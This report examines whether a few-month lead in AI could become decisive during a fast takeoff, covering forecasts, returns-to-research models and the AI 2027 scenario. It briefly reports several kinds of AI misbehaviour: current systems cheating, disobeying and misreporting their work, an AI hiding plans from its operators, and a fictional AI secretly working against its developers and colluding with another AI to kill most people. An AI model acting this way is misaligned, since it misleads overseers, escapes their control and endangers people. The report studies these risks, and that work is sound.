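# Could a lead of a few months in advanced AI become decisive? Fast takeoff and what would slow it

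## What would it mean for a lead of a few months to be decisive?

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and forecasters disagree sharply. If it lasted only months, a company or state that entered it with a small head start might come out with AI so much better than its rivals' that it could impose its will on them before they caught up. Small head starts are common in the technology industry, where being a few months late with a product usually only delays its sales. So the claim that a similar lead in AI could decide who holds power in the world needs an argument. That argument has several parts, and each can fail independently.

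The oldest part of the argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't specify how long each round of design would take or include a rival developer.

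As of December 2026, no machine fits Good's description, but AI already does much of the work of making AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gathered AI companies' own figures. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote a low-single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The best systems finish research tasks that take a human expert hours or days. But they sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or misreport what they did, and they still fail at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems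 are probably approaching that level.

### Fast, moderate and slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom established much of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to one of its chapters, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

Usage has since drifted in more than one direction. Many current writers call a takeoff of months fast, where Bostrom would have said moderate. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, calls months to years slow, because today's systems need lengthy training and so cannot remake themselves within hours. The researcher Paul Christiano, in a definition AI Impacts quotes, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year stretch before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that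 doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times the world's usual rate. A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still feel very fast to people living through it, which is the objection behind the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*.

Here, a fast takeoff means that progress that would have taken years at the earlier pace happens within months. This is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. A gradual takeoff may also be rapid by historical standards, but it is continuous, visible and spread across many developers.

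### What counts as decisive

Bostrom calls the advantage the winner would hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve ..." (quoted in Sotala, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*).

Most of what people call winning an AI race falls well short of a decisive lead. A company could take nearly the whole market for AI and still have to obey courts and pay taxes, and it could still lose its customers to a better product. A country could stay richer than its rivals for decades because its firms adopted AI first, but those rivals would still govern themselves and have their own armies to defend them.

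Even an enormous military lead can lapse. Pimpale gives the example of the United States, which from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s was the only country with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill, and the Soviet Union went on to build its own bombers and missiles. It is unclear whether the early monopoly could have been decisive in Bostrom's sense. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the book's next chapter, disagreed. One thought that a quick attack with the first few bombs might have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that the destruction of a few more cities would not have crippled it.

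Mateusz raises the same doubt using later wars in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis. The United States was "merely much more powerful" than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and that was not enough to get the governments it wanted. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the United States limited what it would do and what it would sacrifice. But those limits show that "decisive" is ambiguous, since whether a capability is enough to dominate can depend on what its holder is willing to do. Pimpale gives the example of a germ weapon that kills 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might count as a route to domination but a democracy could never use.

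Pimpale therefore includes willingness in the definition, asking whether an actor has both the power and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. It is easier to check whether an actor could stop rivals' technology than whether it could achieve "world domination". Bostrom separated the ability from the will to use it, and that separation is worth keeping when judging what a lead makes possible, because a change of leadership can suddenly change the will.

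An actor could have enough of an advantage to threaten everyone with destruction without being able to rule them. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since a ruler might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls the lower bar a *major strategic advantage*, a level of advantage sufficient "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society".

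### Why the same six months can be trivial or enormous

A *lead* is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at a given moment. People often confuse the two.

The gap that a lead of a few months creates depends on how fast things are changing. At six months, a baby is learning to sit. At twelve months, it is pulling itself up on the furniture and may have a first word. But if two people of forty were born six months apart, you couldn't tell which was older. People change fastest when they are young, whereas in a fast takeoff AI would change fastest in the later stages, so the same lead would mean a bigger gap then.

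If some measure of AI doubles every *d* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months is ahead on that measure by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. At that rate, a six-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of 4. If the doubling time were one month, the same lead would be a factor of 64, and if it were two weeks, the factor would be over 8,000.

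Capability rises more slowly than these inputs. Forethought estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, successive generations of OpenAI's language models, takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inputs, or somewhat more. A 64-fold advantage is therefore little more than half a generation, and the 8,000-fold advantage is somewhat more than a whole one. In each of these cases, the follower will still reach the leader's present position in exactly six months, but the leader will have advanced further by then.

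In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how large a lead would have to be. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a three-year lead is equivalent to 30 to 300 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the last three centuries, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. Kokotajlo later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake", so it does not establish that such a lead would be decisive. Converting calendar time into progress is simple multiplication, but it assumes that the lead stays the same length while everything else speeds up. Leaks, spying and imitation could shorten it.

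### How AI research could feed on itself

Good's argument depends on a loop in which better AI produces better AI. Forethought distinguishes three such loops, which differ in what AI would have to take over and in how long one round takes. The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough. They do not account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
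|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new designs into factories and printing a stock of chips: many months | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, from mining onwards | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

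Any of these would bring a burst of progress when AI first took over the work. The burst would fade unless doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubled its output, so that each doubling arrived sooner than the last and progress kept accelerating.

The software loop could run fastest because it doesn't require building anything physical. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists, and further training of a finished model takes much less than three months. AI is also likely to take over this loop first, because the work happens on computers and AI developers can watch their own staff do it and generate the data they need. Chip design is mostly computer work too, but much of the skill passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing a chip requires making one. A *software intelligence explosion* is the case in which software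 improvements alone drive accelerating progress, with no change in the stock of chips.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one cycle of such a loop takes the *generation time*, and argues that earlier models neglected it. Ord also says that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

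In Forethought's analysis, the software loop has the shortest rounds but is the least certain to keep accelerating. If it did, Forethought expects the resulting explosion to begin most probably in the United States and to concentrate power most narrowly, among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve the countries that supply the semiconductor industry, among them Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed new factories might draw in China and the Gulf states. A lead of a few months matters most in the software case, because when each round takes years, a rival a few months behind has missed very little.

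### The links in the claim

A short lead can be decisive only if three conditions are all met. AI research must speed up a great deal once AI does it. Rivals must fail to catch up in time, whether by their own work, by copying or by theft. And the leader must be able to turn better AI into power over people who do not want to submit.

Known objections apply to different steps in the argument that a short lead could be decisive. Chan and colleagues list frictions that would slow the research loop: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and training runs take time. They also mention that capabilities may spread to others, which could help rivals catch up. And they acknowledge that even AI far beyond human level might not greatly speed up technology, because laboratory experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance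 with regulation all take time. That last point concerns the step from capability to power. So does an objection Pimpale reports, that a country under a devastating attack might still launch a few nuclear weapons in response.

People who seem to disagree about takeoff are sometimes forecasting different things. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasters often have different targets in mind: what AI can do technically, how it is used in practice, or how it transforms society. Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions.

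The links are not independent, so one cannot guess a probability for each and multiply them. A huge capability gap would make it easier to turn capability into power, and if power is easy to gain, a small gap may be enough. Sotala argues that an AI might need only a modest edge in one crucial skill, such as biological attack, if attack is easier than defence. Even then, the AI would have to survive and rebuild afterwards without the power stations and factories that people had been running for it. Commenting on KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano said that very fast changes in capability could well bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without them.

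Whether scarce computing power or slow factories would keep a lead from becoming decisive depends on which step they slow and for whom. If every developer has to wait three months for a training run, progress slows for leader and followers alike. The leader is still as many months ahead, but the gap in capability is smaller. A chip shortage that hits only the followers protects the leader, while the same shortage at the leader's data centres lets the others close in. A safety law can help or hinder the leader, depending on which country passes it. Slow factories hold back a leader who wants new weapons, but also a follower who needs new defences. A two-year wait for the leader's factories helps the others only if they can use that time to catch up.

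## Why do some forecasters expect a sudden jump and others a gradual climb?

Forecasters who expect a sudden jump think that AI could improve inside one company's data centres faster than anyone outside could copy it, or perhaps even notice. Those who expect a gradual climb think that AI will spread as it improves, so each new system will arrive when slightly weaker ones are already in wide use. A third group doubts that AI will advance rapidly in either way, because research and industry both need things that extra thinking cannot quickly supply, such as chips, experiments and factories. All three groups accept that AI can help to improve AI, but they disagree about how much one developer could gain from this before the rest of the world caught up or interfered.

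### Can one team leave everyone else behind?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" was their nickname for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky had weeks or hours in mind, much faster than "fast takeoff" means in this report.

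Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It sells almost nothing and uses each improved tool to improve the others. It plans to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Groups of tools sometimes improve one another quickly, but these bursts usually run out. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history were large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

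Hanson thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Engelbart had understood the big ideas long before almost anyone else, but his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have made much difference, because a tool that works well also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

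Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not. A better mouse doesn't make its user any cleverer, whereas a better AI researcher can do the next round of research itself. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build on their own successes more than human teams of toolmakers do.

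Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones, and when winning once makes it easier to win again. Leaks of information narrow the lead, and so does trade, because a winner's suppliers share in its gains. He noted that one early form of life seems to have eliminated every other, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this change mainly to information having become harder to keep secret.

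*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Hanson as expecting a revolution like the agricultural or industrial one, in which many people's inventions build on one another over decades or centuries. The years since have not clearly favoured Hanson or Yudkowsky. Several companies, rather than one secretive team, now build advanced AI, which fits Hanson's view. But Yudkowsky has said that AI in the 2010s advanced much faster, and became general much earlier, than even he had suggested to Hanson.

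Bostrom later made the best-known case for a fast takeoff. He argued that the speed of a takeoff depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. A loop like the one Good described would keep adding to that effort.

### Would the economy change first?

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expected weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

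Christiano argued in 2018 that developers will have a slightly worse AI before they have an extremely capable one. Firms will want to use the slightly worse one too, and its effects should be almost as large. So AI should bring economic growth of, say, 50% a year before it brings 100%, and he guessed that years would separate the two. He expected military advantages to grow in a similar way, so an AI that could overwhelm today's armies would meet armies that already had the previous version.

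Christiano's "gradual" takeoff is still extremely fast, since output that grows by 50% a year doubles in less than two years. His doubling test for a slow takeoff also allows more sudden change than almost any on record. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found them only between about 10,000 and 3,000 BC. This supports Christiano's expectation, though estimates of prehistoric output are rough and very few events in history resemble a takeoff.

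Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

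In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly weaker system would always come first, but denied that its effects would be only slightly weaker. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have made no progress toward space travel. Sometimes the effect depends on crossing a threshold. For example, an AI that could hide most of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them might act.

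Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily than that of brains did. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He said it contained few new ideas and still broke the trend in how well computers played.

Yudkowsky also argued that much useful AI would never get far into the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the wait after that was for bureaucracy. He therefore expected growth to look normal until an AI was powerful enough to get around such obstacles, by which time it would be too late to respond. In his argument, slow customers and regulators make a sudden takeoff more likely, because they keep weaker AI out of the economy without stopping research on stronger AI. Others often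 cite the same delays as reasons to expect a gradual takeoff.

So far, events fit both accounts. AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic, while the world economy has kept growing at roughly its usual rate. Yudkowsky would expect research to advance faster than the economy in this way. But Christiano can reply that today's AI still cannot do most jobs, so the period of very high growth has not begun.

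### A takeoff month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns the fast view into a detailed story. It draws on trends in computing and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months, and China's main developer is called DeepCent.

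In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, a week of research with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 says provide about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed.

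| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Research multiplier | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong coder that needs careful management | 1.5 | DeepCent is about six months behind by the middle of the year |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best research engineers | 3 | China steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | DeepCent is getting the stolen model to run efficiently |
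| June 2027 | An improved Agent-3, which does most of the research | 10 | In July, American rivals release AI close to OpenBrain's best from January |
| August 2027 | A further improved Agent-3 | 25 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | DeepCent is still two months behind |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the amount of work AI does. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal, but its research goes only four times faster than it would without AI. Coding was only one of the things holding research back. Experiments still need chips, and people are still better at *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The pace picks up again once AI acquires this skill. Even in June,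 removing the human researchers would halve the speed of the work.

The theft of Agent-2 leaves China two months behind, but it does not close the gap in capability. DeepCent has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and moves at about half its pace. When algorithmic progress is 25 to 50 times faster than normal, OpenBrain makes four to eight years' worth of ordinary progress in two months.

OpenBrain uses its lead mainly to go faster, keeping Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 for its own research. When American competitors come close in July, it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version that still beats everything they have. The White House makes plans to seize those competitors' data centres if the country's lead is in danger, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The White House also asks for a plan to attack data centres in China.

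Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to vote on whether to slow down and investigate, knowing that DeepCent is two months behind. The story has two endings, depending on the vote, and Lifland described both in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026). If the committee votes to race, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, and AI-run factories and robots multiply in 2028. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal that suits them both, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to develop a safer design, which works, and people survive.

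Both endings include a deal between the United States and China, so in neither does the United States simply conquer China. The lead matters mostly because it gives OpenBrain a little time, but the fear of losing the lead makes that time hard to use. Lifland said the authors had tried to write an ending in which a slowdown gave people a more reliable chance of success, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

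### The case for lasting bottlenecks

People who expect bottlenecks to persist, including the researcher Ege Erdil, would dispute this story on at least two points. Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes their argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. They argue that a shortage of computing power stops AI from improving too quickly, and that the time it takes to build factories and satisfy regulators stops AI from transforming the economy too quickly. If they are right on both points, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again. This process takes decades, so a lead of a few months matters little.

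Alexander rejects the part about AI research. He argues that since algorithms account for about half of progress, ten times faster work on algorithms would make AI improve about five times faster overall without any extra chips. Sceptics reply that researchers can't find better algorithms without running experiments, which need chips. Alexander grants that this slows things down, but thinks smarter and faster researchers would still get more out of the same chips. Most of the AI researchers consulted for the scenario said they would work somewhat faster with many AI helpers and no more computing power. This is weak support for an explosion, because they were guessing about conditions nobody had worked in, and we can't tell from "somewhat faster" whether each gain would be large enough to bring about the next.

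If Alexander is right about research and the sceptics are right about the economy, the outcome would be the one Yudkowsky expects, with superintelligent AI in a data centre while the world outside looks much as it did a year before.

### What the scenario's authors have changed

The story's writers, who work at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, have since given more weight to some of these bottlenecks. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that, with Lifland's estimates, put superhuman coding three to five years later than the old one had. The biggest reason was that the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model treated each software improvement as no harder to find than the last, and it also contained a bug. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another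 year. Most of the shift came from correcting the model rather than from events in the world.

The new model also gave a slower takeoff. In the old one, with typical settings, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, so progress kept accelerating. In the new model's typical case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only better research taste drives it. More chips and better coding can still make up for that, and in 38% of simulations research taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. After adjusting the results by judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three. Kokotajlo still expected much the same events as in the story, perhaps a year or two later, but did not expect any one company to have as large a lead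 as OpenBrain.

Forecast dates have since moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such dates are very sensitive to the model's parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that changing one of the 33 could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

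For a developer a few months ahead, the time between milestones matters more than the dates. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median estimate was about 15 months from an automated coder to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every mental task, and about two years from an automated coder to superintelligence. He also thought there was roughly a one-in-five chance that superintelligence would take ten years or more from the same starting point. If progress were even over those 15 months, a company six months ahead would be 40% of the way to expert-level AI when its follower automated coding. If superintelligence took ten years, the same lead would cover only 5% of that time.

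The group graded its story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as the story had predicted. The story was clearly wrong about China, which had apparently not merged its AI projects or given them the expected priority by mid-2026. Its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The group graded its own work, and some of the grades depend on estimates, such as how much AI speeds up research. The group also changed its model to include the time developers need to retrain an AI with each new method, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so the dates leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

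### What forecasters expect, and how well they have done

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who have worked on the same models for years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a small survey of other people. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other kinds of events. One question was whether AI progress would at least triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

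The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The researchers then asked how those estimates would change if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Both groups thought success on a set of day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many of them already expected AI to manage that by 2027.

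The two groups were fairly close on whether research would speed up, but they disagreed much more about whether faster research would quickly change the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and an increase in disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can, while many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would still prevent such upheavals.

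Eighteen participants are too few to settle much, and METR warns that the experts do not represent the field. On several questions, the participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. They also answered in 2025, before AI was writing most of the code at a leading developer.

Older forecasts offer a longer record, but nearly all concern when advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project reviewed several. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, which he later revised to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully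 automate every occupation, although the two milestones sound almost the same.

Davidson underestimated the pace of progress and *AI 2027* has so far overestimated it, but neither error is much evidence about the speed of a takeoff. Someone could correctly predict the year of the first automated coder and still be wrong about whether superintelligence would follow in nine months or thirty years. A forecaster can also be right about research and wrong about the economy. If research does speed up that much, this will be true of at least one of the two groups in METR's survey.

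Evidence about takeoff is only starting to appear. Lifland thinks the most important unknown is how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general capabilities grow, and told AXRP that almost nobody had studied this publicly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions early, unpublished results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If that also holds for research whose answers are harder to check, AI is closer to doing the whole job of research than the authors had thought. Researchers would need to repeat the measurements on successive models to show how fast the skill is improving.

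## How does a lead of a few months become a large gap in capability?

A leader that replaced its human researchers with AI would work much faster than its follower until the follower did the same. After that, the gap would keep widening only if progress continued to accelerate.

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly the research workforce grows and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the number of chips stays fixed. After two papers, the AI is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half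 months. In this case, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. The workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

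### The standard model

Economists express the same idea as an equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because people duplicate each other's work or wait for results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the good ideas run out.

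Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. But once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of E, and leaving out a constant, gives:

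growth rate = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

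Replacing E with A is exact if better software only makes AI workers cheaper to run. If it also makes them smarter, the replacement requires assuming that their value as researchers rises in proportion to A, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

### Is r above 1?

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, because no company has achieved it. Researchers instead compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, but those for the other two fields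 were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

The data behind these estimates are poor. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the method of connecting network layers that language models took from computer vision. There is also no year-by-year record of software quality, only an average rate of improvement. When Ho and Whitfill replaced the paper counts with OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing since 2022, their figures implied an r just below 1. All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly. Under one common assumption, r would be a third as high with a fixed stock of chips, which would put every estimate below 1.

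Eth and Davidson gathered earlier estimates of r for other kinds of software, which ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Their best guess for AI was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. So an r above 1 is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to show it is likely.

### What happens to a six-month lead

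Chan and colleagues calculated what would follow if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each time software efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software progress has recently taken to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. By then about 17 months have passed, and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

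The table below applies these numbers to two competitors to show what happens to a lead. Chan and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the table is an illustration, not a forecast. The leader fully automates its research at month 0. The follower does so six months later and then goes through the same stages. Each doubles the quality of its software every 4.5 months until it automates.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software | Follower's software | Gap |
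|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| 15.1 | 64 | 5.5 | 12 times |
| 17.2 | 512 | 10 | 50 times |

The gap would stay at 2.5 times under plain exponential growth, but acceleration widens it to 50 times, mostly in the last two months.

The follower is exactly six months behind in every row. If the leader ran out of improvements at month 17, the follower would reach the same level at month 23. The gap would have been more than tenfold for only about six months in total. The leader would have to use its advantage in that time, or in less if the follower found a quicker way to catch up, such as copying.

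A 50-fold gap may also matter less than it sounds. Forethought estimates that it is only a little more than half the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A follower with many more chips could make up some of the difference by running more AI researchers.

If r is above 1, the gap will widen, but how fast depends heavily on λ, which is even harder to estimate than r. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, and Ord takes 1 as the maximum. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With λ at 0.6 and r still at about 1.4, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Nine doublings then take 27 months, and a six-month lead becomes an 8-fold gap instead of a 50-fold one.

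### The advantage of automating first

A gap could open even if r is below 1, because AI would suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, while leading developers employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

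Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut the doubling time of AI software from six months to one or two. Chan and colleagues' growth calculation leaves out this speed-up because it starts from today's pace. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the doubling time falls to one month, but r is only 0.7, so each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about 30-fold in ten months.

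If the follower automated six months after the leader in this example, the gap would grow from 2 times to about 13 times by the time the follower automated. Over the next four months it would fall to about 4 times, because the follower would be making quick early gains while the leader's progress slowed. The leader's advantage would be greatest just before the follower automated, and waiting past that point would reduce it.

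### Why each round would have to keep getting shorter

If every doubling took 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months. Software quality and the gap between the leader and a follower would both become infinite. The standard equation gives this result whenever r is even slightly above 1, though nobody seriously expects it to happen.

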